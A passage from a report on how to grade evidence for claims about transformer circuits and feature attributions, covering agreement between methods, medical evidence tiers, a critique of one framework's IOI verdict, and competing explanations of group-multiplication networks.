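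They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two methods rank the words identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The average between methods was 0.27. Ignoring ties, two methods therefore put a pair of words in the same order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement with the attention scores averaged 0.17. The methods agreed much less about DistilBERT, a small transformer (0.11), than about a simpler, older type of network (0.43).

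The averages leave out comparisons between a method and its close relative, because similar algorithms would inflate them. For DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients had correlations of 0.39 to 0.55 with a variant of itself, but only 0.05 to 0.22 with DeepLIFT, a less closely related method. A researcher could therefore make an explanation look well supported by choosing related methods.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging methods by how closely their rankings agree, unless the correct ranking is known. Several rankings might be equally faithful to a model. For example, if two words in a sentence contradict each other, there may be no fact about which one matters more. Low agreement therefore doesn't show that a method is bad, and high agreement shows only that two rankings are similar. Neely and colleagues recommend testing each method's properties directly.

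This is a strong objection to the common practice of validating a new method by its correlation with old ones. A catalogue of evaluation techniques by DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists 19 papers that compare explanation methods with one another. It also cites a warning by Kumar and colleagues that such comparisons can pass on shared biases.

The objection is weaker when researchers use agreement to support a particular claim. If methods rarely agree, their agreement is less likely to be a coincidence. But this helps only if they usually disagree because their errors are unrelated. If they disagree because they measure different things, it is unclear what their occasional agreement would support.

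Even when two methods agree on nearly all of a circuit's components, one method's circuit can fail because it lacks a crucial connection. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared circuits from a gradient-based method, edge attribution patching (EAP), with circuits that researchers had found by hand. For indirect object identification (IOI), the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0%. For the greater-than task, the figure was 51%.

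In Eftekharizadeh's experiment on self-explanation, attribution, transport and recoverability all failed their controls, so agreement among their initial positive results would have been misleading.

### A matrix for detecting shared bias

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate the trait a test measures from the effects of the measurement method. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and correlate all the results. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) describes a version in which the traits might be the coherence and relevance of a summary, and the methods might be different human raters. Two raters' scores for coherence should correlate strongly. If one rater's scores for coherence and relevance correlate even more strongly, the scores may mostly reflect how generous that rater is.

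For model internals, the traits could be two circuits in GPT-2 small, one for IOI and one for the greater-than task. One method scores each of the model's 144 attention heads by the effect of patching it, and the other by how accurately a probe can read the relevant information from its output. Each cell below is the correlation between two sets of 144 scores. The numbers are invented.

| | Patching, IOI | Patching, greater-than | Probing, IOI | Probing, greater-than |
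|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, IOI | 0.90 | | | |
| Patching, greater-than | 0.30 | 0.88 | | |
| Probing, IOI | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.85 | |
| Probing, greater-than | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

The diagonal shows how well each analysis agrees with itself on new prompts. The values 0.65 and 0.60 compare different methods on the same circuit, and high values there are evidence of *convergent validity*. The other four compare different circuits and should be lower. If they are, that is evidence of *discriminant validity*.

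Now suppose that both methods favour heads with large outputs, whatever the task. The values 0.65 and 0.60 might not change, but the four comparisons between different circuits could rise to between 0.6 and 0.7. Patching for IOI would then agree with probing for the wrong task about as well as with probing for the right one, and a researcher who had calculated only the 0.65 would not notice.

If only the two comparisons within a single method rose (0.30 and 0.35), each method would have a bias of its own. Campbell and Fiske's criteria, as *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists them, require the trait to matter more than the method, so a large enough rise would fail them. But this kind of bias harms triangulation less, because the two methods don't share it.

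In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to AI benchmarks and found large method effects. They ranked 53 models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, also correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

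The matrix can give false alarms, because two circuits may really share heads, such as the induction heads that help with many tasks, and this would also raise the correlations between circuits. The best circuits to compare are therefore ones that probably have little in common.

The matrix can also miss an artefact that affects only one circuit. If both methods picked out heads that detect the subject of the final clause rather than the repeated name, their correlation for IOI would rise and the evidence for the claim would look stronger.

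*F03 — Convergent Validity*, part of an online framework for validating circuits, already uses a version of the matrix. It treats a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong agreement, but it compares methods on one task at a time, so it omits the comparisons between circuits needed to reveal a shared bias. The framework does warn that agreement might come from a shared bias.

### What makes two methods different

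A standard with a tier for triangulated claims needs a rule for which methods count as different. *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity*, from the same framework as F03, requires methods from at least two "evidence families", such as causal and structural, so two kinds of ablation don't qualify. The criterion also suggests a minimum overlap of 50% on the Jaccard index for circuits of up to 20 components. At that threshold, two 20-head circuits in GPT-2 small would have to share at least 14 heads, while two random sets of 20 heads would share about three.

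The framework's own result fails this test because a circuit derived from a model's weights and one found by EAP had almost no components in common. The project reports this disagreement as a finding and suggests three possible explanations: one method is flawed, the methods detect different real properties, or the claimed circuit is too vaguely defined.

But the families are a poor guide to shared errors. C5 also says that methods from any two rows of its table make a valid test, even though two of those rows, EAP and activation patching, are both labelled causal. It classifies distributed alignment search as representational, and therefore as a different kind of method from activation patching. Yet both methods copy activations between runs, so both can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

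A better rule would require researchers to list the ways each method could support a false claim, and to show that no single error would explain all the results. This is close to what Lawlor and colleagues require. The list should include errors in the data. *Triangulation in biomedical research* points out that errors in a single data source can bias several methods in the same direction. In interpretability, the shared source could be a set of prompts or an SAE. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* accordingly allows approaches to differ in their methods, samples or measurements. By this reasoning, patching on two very different sets of prompts could sometimes be more informative than patching and probing on the same set.

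The rule should also specify how to compare the results. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits for choosing the next step in a proof between an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Many attention heads had tied scores. When the researchers broke ties by a fixed rule, the two models seemed to share many of their ten highest-scoring heads, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

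Researchers should choose their methods in advance and report every result. Gutierrez and colleagues warn that triangulation gives researchers many analyses, so they can pick the ones they like. Suppose a researcher in the worked example runs five independent methods, gets three positives and two negatives, and reports only the positives. Readers would put the claim's probability at 83%, but the full results support only 28%.

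Researchers could also measure shared errors by running several methods on networks with known circuits and counting how often they all support the same false claim. This would miss artefacts that occur only in ordinary language models, but it could detect a large shared artefact with little data. With the 20% artefact in the example, all three methods would support about 10 of 50 false claims, compared with one or two if their errors were independent. Detecting a 1% artefact would probably take well over a thousand false claims, but an artefact that small would lower the probability by only about four percentage points.

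## Graded tiers of evidence modelled on medicine

Doctors often have to judge a treatment from evidence of uneven quality, such as a few randomised trials, some observational studies and a plausible account of how the treatment works. Medical reviewers grade the evidence to show how far doctors can rely on it. Several researchers have also proposed grades for claims about model internals, and Lan and colleagues cite GRADE, a medical grading system, as a precedent.

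### How medicine grades evidence

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s, at first ranked evidence mainly by study design. A typical ranking puts randomised trials first, then cohort studies, which track groups of people over time, and case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't. Reports of individual cases rank lower, and expert opinion and reasoning from physiology come last.

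Randomised trials rank first because chance decides who receives the treatment. *何以为证* (2026), a Chinese article on mechanisms as causal evidence in medicine, discusses the statistician Ronald Fisher's farm experiments. Fisher chose at random which neighbouring plots to fertilise, planted genetically identical crops in all of them and repeated the comparison many times. If the fertilised plots yielded more, he could attribute the difference to the fertiliser.

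A ranking by design has an obvious flaw, since a small, badly run trial outranks a large, careful cohort study. GRADE, which methodologists and clinicians introduced in 2004, therefore treats the design only as a starting point. Reviewers consider all the evidence on one outcome together and choose one of four levels:

- *High*: the true effect is very probably close to the estimate.
- *Moderate*: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different.
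- *Low*: the true effect may well be substantially different.
- *Very low*: the true effect is probably substantially different.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies at "low". Reviewers move it down if the studies have a high risk of bias, contradict one another, cover patients or outcomes other than those in question, or give imprecise estimates, or if negative results appear to have gone unpublished. They can move it up if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the remaining biases would probably have hidden the effect. For example, trials of a drug in young adults might count as moderate evidence about older patients, and as low if the estimates were also imprecise.

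### Five tiers for circuit claims

Mechanistic Validity, the online framework that sets an overlap threshold for agreeing circuits, has a more elaborate system and cites GRADE as one of the systems it is modelled on. It names no author and lists its taxonomy as last updated on 16 May 2026.

The framework covers claims that a component implements some computation in a particular model. A reviewer asks five questions about each claim:

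- *Construct validity*: does the claim concern a clear and coherent concept?
- *Measurement validity*: can we trust the instrument that produced the numbers?
- *Internal validity*: does the component perform the computation, or only take part in it?
- *External validity*: does the finding hold outside the tested conditions?
- *Interpretive validity*: does the evidence justify the researchers' account of the mechanism?

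Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out five tiers, and the answers determine which one the claim falls into. A claim must meet the requirements of its own tier and every tier below it.

| Tier | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined component or concept, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size; the effect is large; the researchers state the level of description, such as an algorithm or a set of components |
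| 3. Mechanistically supported | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour within a stated tolerance; ablating it affects other behaviours much less; the result repeats across prompts, ablation methods or seeds; the metric is reliable, and a published reference value exists for comparison |
| 4. Triangulated | At least two methods with different assumptions agree; different search procedures find overlapping circuits; the mechanism appears on new kinds of prompt or in another model size; different methods have confirmed at least two of three or more predictions |
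| 5. Validated (within scope) | The researchers know what every component does, have confirmed a new quantitative prediction, and have tested where the mechanism stops working |

An accurate probe alone leaves a claim at tier 1, because nobody has intervened on the model. No amount of correlational evidence can make up for a missing ablation. This is stricter than GRADE, in which a very large effect can raise the grade of an observational study.

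The framework also has a *weakest-link rule*. Each type of validity sets a ceiling c on the tier, and the lowest ceiling applies:

tier ≤ min(c_construct, c_measurement, c_internal, c_external, c_interpretive).

A claim with excellent interventions but an unreliable metric therefore stays at tier 1. A hypothetical audit by Lan and colleagues shows why. Researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The auditors approve the prompts and baselines and reproduce the main plots. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead compute the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. The central claim fails even though the study passed the other checks.

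Two verdicts sit outside the ladder. A claim is *underdetermined* if the evidence E is about equally likely under rival explanations, so that P(E | H₁) ≈ P(E | H₂). The framework's example is the docstring circuit, which might track the names of a Python function's arguments or copy from a fixed position. A claim is *disconfirmed* if one of its predictions fails, if the result is an artefact of the method, or if the concept proves incoherent, as it would if researchers could not separate a "gender bias circuit" from the model's ordinary knowledge about gender.

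Reviewers report the tier together with the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope of the claim. This is probably more useful than the tier alone, because other researchers can see which experiment to run next.

### The verdict on the IOI circuit

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small applies 27 criteria. The circuit passes nine, partly meets eight and does poorly on one. The other nine have no result.

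| Validity | Passed | Partly met | Weak or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Falsifiability; plausible structure in the weights | Minimality; agreement between methods | Specificity to the task |
| Measurement | Separation from a random baseline | Stability across templates; coverage of the behaviour | Reliability; sensitivity; calibration |
| Internal | Necessity; sufficiency | Consistency | Specificity of the damage; control of confounds |
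| External | Size of effect | Graded response; robustness | Steering; side effects; other architectures |
| Interpretive | Stated level of description; evidence suited to that level; coherent account | Honest scope | Exclusion of alternatives (weak) |

On construct validity, the weights of the name mover heads have the structure needed for copying. But the backup heads make it unclear whether the circuit is minimal. The case study also found no test of whether the same 26 heads handle related tasks, such as subject-verb agreement.

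The circuit passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency only for the original ablation method, since Miller and colleagues had shown that faithfulness depends heavily on which method is used. The result is consistent across names and two word orders, but the case study found no checks on models trained from other random seeds and no test of specificity. If ablating the circuit damaged many other abilities just as badly, the circuit might be a general bottleneck rather than a mechanism for this task.

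The measurement problems mostly concern the 87% faithfulness score. The case study found no confidence interval for it and no reference standard for judging whether 87% is good. On external validity, the circuit has a large effect on its own task, but the case study found no attempts to use it to steer the model or to look for it in other models.

The proposed algorithm is coherent and fits the order of the layers. The weak point is that other circuits might explain the behaviour equally well, a finding the case study attributes to Méloux and colleagues. Mahale's multiverse analysis is more direct evidence of this, since its IOI circuits hardly overlapped, though many of them barely performed the task.

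The overall verdict is "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported". The circuit meets the tier 2 requirements of necessity, a large effect and a stated level of description, but it misses tier 3 because of the gaps in specificity, reliability and calibration. The word "approaching" has no formal meaning, because a claim that meets only some of a tier's requirements stays in the tier below.

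A strict reviewer could justify leaving this circuit at tier 1. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* requires reviewers to establish that a measurement is reliable and sensitive before they interpret interventions that rely on it, and this circuit has no results for either criterion.

### Errors behind the verdict

The case study uses the 87% figure in two incompatible ways. Under sufficiency, it correctly reports that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference when everything else is ablated, but two later passages describe 87% as the drop after ablating the circuit.

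These are different experiments. If F(M) is the full model's logit difference, F(C) the circuit's and F(M \ C) that of the model without the circuit, then

share recovered by the circuit = F(C) / F(M),

share lost without the circuit = 1 − F(M \ C) / F(M).

The share of performance that a circuit recovers when run alone can differ from the share the model loses without it. If a model has two redundant circuits, running one alone recovers 100% of performance, but removing it loses nothing. The 87% therefore doesn't measure how well the rest of the model could perform without the IOI circuit.

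The error matters because the supposed drop is the only number in the case study's table of three circuits and four tasks, which is designed to show whether each circuit affects only its own task. With the error corrected, all twelve cells would be empty. Better evidence that the circuit is necessary comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that removing it did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model.

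Other entries are also doubtful:

- The case study reports that ablating one name mover head lowers the logit difference by about 1.2. Wang and colleagues found that ablating all three lowered it by only 5%, or about 0.18. The larger number may be a direct effect that leaves out the response of the backup heads.
- It gives a pass for evidence suited to an algorithmic claim, but a later table concludes that there is no valid evidence at that level.
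- It notes that nobody has reported the overlap between circuits found from activations and from weights, then estimates the overlap at 0.61.
- It marks down the study for using only mean ablation, although Wang and colleagues also replaced activations with ones from other prompts.

Correcting these entries would probably leave the circuit at tier 2, since the missing specificity test is enough to keep it out of tier 3. But the uncorrected entries could easily mislead a reader about why it belongs in tier 2.

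### Disagreements between the framework's pages

The framework is also inconsistent about the order of its tiers. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* reverses tiers 3 and 4, placing "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported". If a regulator required the fourth tier, the evidence a company needed would depend on which page it followed.

According to the same page, no published paper has reached the top tier. Yet Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* places two results there, both of which apply only to toy models. One is the explanation of how a small transformer does modular addition, and the other is the theory of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

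Individual verdicts also differ between the description of the tiers and the case studies. The circuit for the greater-than task and "copy suppression", a mechanism that stops a model from wrongly repeating a word, are both at tier 3 in the description but at tier 2 in the case studies. The docstring circuit, the example of an underdetermined claim, is also at tier 2 in the case studies.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* lists the "robust core" of the IOI circuit as triangulated. This core consists of the heads on which the original analysis and two automatic methods, ACDC and EAP-IG, agree. It is hard to see why the core should rank two tiers above the whole circuit, since nobody has tested the core's specificity either. All three methods also rely on changing activations or estimating the effect of doing so, and according to the same page, variants of patching are closer to replication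 than to triangulation.

The rules for tier 3 are also unclear. In the main description, sufficiency under one well-understood ablation method is enough. But under Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3*, reviewers should move a claim back to tier 2 if its sufficiency depends on the ablation method. Better tests of specificity and measurement could therefore raise the IOI circuit to tier 3 under the first rule, but the results from Miller and colleagues would return it to tier 2 under the second.

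Even the worked examples in Mechanistic Validity conflict. *How to Write a Verdict Statement* grades a claim about an MLP layer and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small as causally suggestive, although necessity, the main requirement for that tier, has not been tested. *Verdict Anatomy* grades a claim about the same layer and task as "mechanistically supported", though that example may only illustrate the format.

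An editor could fix most of these problems. The conflicting verdicts on published circuits are more worrying because they suggest that the same rules can give the same evidence two different grades. Before using the tiers to compare papers, a journal would need to know how often independent reviewers assign a paper the same tier.

Software could remove some of this disagreement. *Evidence Tiers*, the documentation for another scheme, describes how to derive grades such as "suggestive", "causal tested unstable" and "cross-model confirmed" from the outcomes of fixed tests. It recommends publishing the protocol version, which tests failed and which tests nobody ran. Two people who ran the same tests on the same data should get the same grade, but somebody still has to choose the tests and their pass marks.

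### Grading methods, claims or papers

A grade can apply to a method, a single claim or a whole paper. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades methods by whether they produce claims that a test could refute, whether they find the same mechanism again under changed conditions, and whether their findings predict behaviour on new inputs.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
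|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks trained to predict named concepts first and base the answer on those. No method in the table meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the training data. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature found in chat data that failed to generalise to web text.

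Their example of a translation model shows why reproducibility isn't enough. The model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and one neuron controls the choice. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron might detect men or it might detect doctors, and only detecting doctors would be a bias. Both descriptions fit every example that resembles the training data, but they make different predictions about a woman who is a doctor, so a researcher has to test such cases before deciding whether to edit the neuron.

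The table has the same weakness as medicine's old ranking by study design. It gives probing one set of ratings, even though probing supports some claims far better than others. It also omits activation patching and ablation, the methods behind most circuit claims.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade each claim in a paper separately and reject a single score for the whole paper. Their survey of SAE research sets out what counts as weak, moderate and stronger evidence for four kinds of claim: that a description fits a feature, that a feature predicts something, that it plays a role in a mechanism, and that researchers can use it to control a task.

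For a mechanistic role, unexplained changes in behaviour are weak evidence, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence includes tests of alternative pathways and controls for the SAE's own errors. Such a control is needed because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing the original activation with an edited reconstruction changes more than the chosen feature. To avoid this, a researcher can add only the intended change:

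h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where h is the original activation, z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit, and D converts them into activations. If the researcher changes no features, h stays exactly as it was.

For claims about controlling a model's behavior on a task, stronger evidence instead includes fair comparisons with simpler methods and checks for side effects. A steering feature could do well on those tests even if the evidence for its role in the unmodified model is weak. A single score would hide this difference from a developer who wants to know both whether an intervention works and what it shows about the unmodified model.

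Lan and colleagues sketch a numerical approach for one narrow claim, that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. A researcher enters whether the circuit performs the task, how large it is and how much performance falls when each connection is removed. Probabilistic Soft Logic, a system that allows statements to be partly true, then combines these inputs into a minimality score between 0 and 1. Thresholds such as 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 convert the score into a grade from A to E.

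The sketch has no results from real circuits. The IOI circuit would presumably lose marks for the unnecessary connections that Shi and colleagues found in it. Letter grades also create sharp boundaries that the measurements may not justify. A score just above 0.95 would get a better grade than one just below it, although changing the ablation method could easily change a score by more than the gap between them.

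Lan and colleagues' proposal for tracing claims may be more useful. Researchers would link each claim to the specific plots, experiments and assumptions that support it, and could then trace the sources behind those. If an assumption proved false, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. Lan and colleagues expect researchers to disagree about what a claim depends on, so they would let people keep competing versions of the graph of these links. Tracing the supposed 87% drop would lead to an experiment that measured something else.

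They also tried a simple checklist on a toy explanation of the IOI circuit, using a language model to check the text for each of ten kinds of evidence. The model found eight, but nothing on repeating the analysis with different seeds or on ties when removing components. Even with a score of eight out of ten, those two gaps would leave open whether another run would find a different circuit.

### Medicine's dispute over hierarchies

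Philosophers have criticised evidence hierarchies within medicine too. In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), Jacob Stegenga argues that medicine should abandon them, including the most sophisticated ones. A study's quality depends on many things besides its design, such as how many patients dropped out and whether the people assessing them knew who had received the treatment. How much each matters depends on the question, so a fixed ranking can put the less informative study first.

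Mechanistic Validity partly avoids this objection by assessing 27 criteria, but it then uses the weakest type of validity to choose a tier. Its *Design Principles* reject a single numerical score because two claims with the same score can have very different strengths, but so can two claims in the same tier. The IOI circuit is in tier 2 and includes a detailed account of what the heads do, yet a claim with no such account could also reach tier 2 through a single well-controlled ablation. A reader therefore needs the full list of results, and the tier is mainly useful as a warning against claiming too much.

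Another dispute is over how much weight to give reasoning about how a treatment works. Early advocates of evidence-based medicine gave it little, because many plausible mechanisms had misled doctors. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally requires showing both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism links them. An apparent difference might come from bias, and a mechanism might have a negligible effect or be cancelled out by another one.

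The thesis requires researchers to establish both a correlation and the existence of a mechanism, but it does not assign a separate kind of study to each. In a diagram by Williamson, studies that measure an association can support both. Marchionni and Reijula, in *What is mechanistic evidence*, go further and deny that mechanistic evidence is a different kind of evidence. They define it as information about the causal pathway between an intervention and its outcome. *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (2018), from a programme that aims to add mechanisms to evidence-based medicine, distinguishes evidence of a mechanism from a just-so story about one.

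The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, discussed in *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (Berzuini and Bernardinelli, 2026), shows why doctors distrust mechanistic reasoning but can't do without it. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats seemed sensible. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, did suppress them, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

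The trial settled whether to give those drugs to such patients but not what caused the deaths, and each possible explanation suggests a different next study. The extra beats might contribute to sudden death while the drugs caused harm in another way, in which case a different drug could still help. The harm might come from the way these drugs suppress the beats, so similar drugs would also be harmful. Or heart damage might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, and suppressing the beats would not prevent the deaths.

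A high GRADE rating means confidence in the size of an effect, such as how much a drug reduces deaths. The equivalent in interpretability is confidence that ablating certain attention heads lowers the logit difference by a certain amount. But researchers usually want to claim that the heads carry out a particular algorithm, which is more like explaining why the drug works. Evidence that would earn the top grade in medicine could therefore leave the main claim about a model largely untested.

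Berzuini and Bernardinelli propose that, before a study, researchers write down the competing explanations, the assumptions behind each, and the results that would change their minds. They have not yet shown that this works better than an ordinary review of a study's rationale. But it would suit circuit research, where researchers are often left unsure which of several explanations is right.

### Experiments that medicine can't run

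Medicine's ranking of evidence by study design is less justified for networks, because a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change only one component. The difference between the outputs is the exact effect of that change on that prompt. Doctors can't observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug under identical conditions, so they compare groups and assign patients at random to make the groups similar.

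Fisher needed neighbouring plots and genetically identical crops to make a fair comparison. Researchers can compare runs of a network under almost perfectly matched conditions, and each repetition takes few resources. Because nearly anyone with access to the model can intervene on it, the use of intervention is a poor basis for separating strong claims from weak ones. The harder questions are whether the altered activation resembles anything the model naturally produces, whether the prompts are representative, and whether another explanation fits equally well.

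Access to the internals also allows more precise tests. In one of Berzuini and Bernardinelli's examples, two treatments act on different targets, but both affect a shared process K, which changes a measurement M and an outcome Y. If the treatments affect Y only through M, then

change in Y = b × change in M,

with the same b for both treatments. Finding the same b is evidence against explanations in which each target has its own separate effect on Y. But K might instead affect Y directly, with M as a mere by-product. In research on cholesterol, for example, M could be the level of LDL in the blood and K the activity of the receptors that remove it.

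To tell these explanations apart, doctors would need a treatment that changes M without changing K or affecting Y by another route. Such a treatment may not exist. In a network, a researcher can overwrite M and leave K alone if both are activations. The result could still mislead if the new value of M activated a dormant pathway, so the researcher would also have to check the pathway the network normally uses.

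This freedom should affect how strict the tiers are. A medical grade may stay low for decades because the decisive trial would be unethical or too expensive. Neither reason explains most of the nine missing results for the IOI circuit. GPT-2 small is public and runs on an ordinary computer, so researchers could ablate the circuit and measure the damage to other tasks. For a small public model, a standard could reasonably treat an untested criterion as the researchers' omission. Frontier models are different, because outsiders usually can't inspect the weights and the number of possible interventions is much larger.

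Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* draws a different contrast, claiming that a damaged brain cannot adapt and that an ablated network has no chance to recalibrate. Both claims are doubtful, because people often recover some abilities after a stroke as other parts of the brain take over, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for missing name movers within a single run.

But the same page suggests an experiment that would be impossible in a patient. Researchers could train GPT-2 small until it no longer completes IOI prompts correctly, then check whether the name mover heads have lost the weights that let them copy names. Losing those weights would support the claim that the heads perform the task. If the heads still had them, the result would be harder to interpret, because training might have blocked the answer elsewhere and left the original mechanism in place.

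## Who could set the standard

Evidence tiers have no effect until somebody applies them, and many findings about model internals reach readers without any outside review. Researchers publish them through five main channels:

| Channel | Who checks the work before publication | Who checks it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own site, such as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread | Whoever the laboratory chooses | Readers who respond elsewhere |
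| Forum posts, for example on LessWrong | Nobody, unless the author asks | Commenters, in public under the post |
| Preprints on arXiv | Moderators, who do not review the findings | Readers who respond elsewhere |
| Workshops | Reviewers, often under lighter rules than a conference's | Attendees and later researchers |
| Conferences | Several reviewers | Later researchers |

Outside review doesn't reliably catch missing assumptions. Lin and Liu audited ten hand-picked papers and found that four didn't explicitly state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Two of the four had appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, but the other two had passed review, one at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and one at a workshop. The sample is too small to compare publication venues.

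Some of the most useful checking happens informally. Variengien's lower causal scrubbing scores for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit appeared in a comment under a forum post, so anyone who reads only the conference paper will see the 87% but not the later 50%. Researchers on X debated the results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and random networks, and one pointed out that others had already done the experiment at least three times. Lan and colleagues warn that such discussions are hard to find and that the site's owner or the author can delete them.

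If the model is closed, outsiders can't repeat the experiment. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic's researchers described SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights are not public. Other researchers can train SAEs on an open model to see whether the method gives similar results, but they can't check whether a particular feature in Claude does what the researchers claim. The open-source replication of the hidden-goal experiment has the same limit. Because it used Llama 3.3 70B, it tests the experiment's design on another model and not the original findings.

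### Two explanations of one small network

The main example Lan and colleagues give of the need for a standard involves networks that anyone can train. The networks learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements. Carrying out one permutation and then another always amounts to some third permutation, and the 120 permutations of five objects, combined this way, form what mathematicians call a *group*. Each network takes two permutations, x and y, and gives every possible answer z a score:

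score(z) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

Neuron i adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and ReLU replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. uᵢ(z) is the neuron's weight for answer z, and b(z) is a constant for that answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use representation theory. A *representation* ρ assigns each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two permutations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and scores each answer by

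tr(ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)),

where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The result is largest for the right answer, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity matrix. The researchers supported this account by analysing the networks' weights and outputs and by running ablations.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same architecture and task but reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the "matrices" are just 1 and −1. Instead, nearly every neuron sorted permutations into *cosets*, which are equal-sized sets such as "all permutations that send 1 to 5". In their example of a neuron for that set, x and y each contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the two contributions cancel exactly when the combined permutation sends 1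 to 5. The neuron can fire only when they don't cancel, so if it fires, the combined permutation doesn't send 1 to 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of numbers, are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For example, the network's scores correlate with the matrix formula, but a network that effectively counts how many cosets two permutations share would produce the same correlation. They could not replicate the rest of the evidence.

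Both papers passed peer review at ICML, another leading conference. In October 2024, about 20 months after the first preprint, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues reported structure that both papers had missed, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. For permutations of five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which each permutation's matrix rearranges. A neuron that reads one of these vectors will have weights built from a single representation, as the first paper observed. It will also respond the same way to all permutations that move the vector to the same place, which produces the cosets in the second paper.

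The two groups had therefore described the neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to give an answer. The first account left the ReLU step unexplained, and the second did not determine which of many possible weights the network should use.

### Testing the rival explanations

Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into proofs about a network's accuracy. They used each explanation to build an idealised network, then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points above any other, and the real network's lead can be at most 6 points smaller, the real network must get that answer right. A good explanation should make it possible to prove high accuracy in less time than it takes to run the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

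For 45 of 100 trained networks, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and the calculation took about a third as long as running every pair. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. This is only weak evidence against cosets, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal account into a program, and they acknowledge that their choices may have been too pessimistic. The new explanation also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks did not match the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the required pairs of vectors.

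They also repeated the interventions that had persuaded Stander and colleagues, but on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the required kind, so the coset explanation must be false for these networks. The table shows average accuracy after each intervention.

| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.6% |
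| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.7% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.9% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83% |

Every intervention had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also reduced the loss in both, a result that Stander and colleagues had counted against the matrix account. Wu and colleagues explain it without relying on the coset account. For any sum s,

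ReLU(s) = (s + |s|) / 2.

The s/2 terms cancel across neurons, so using |s| instead roughly doubles the network's scores. If the network is already almost always right, this makes it more confident in the right answers and lowers the loss.

### What a standard would have changed

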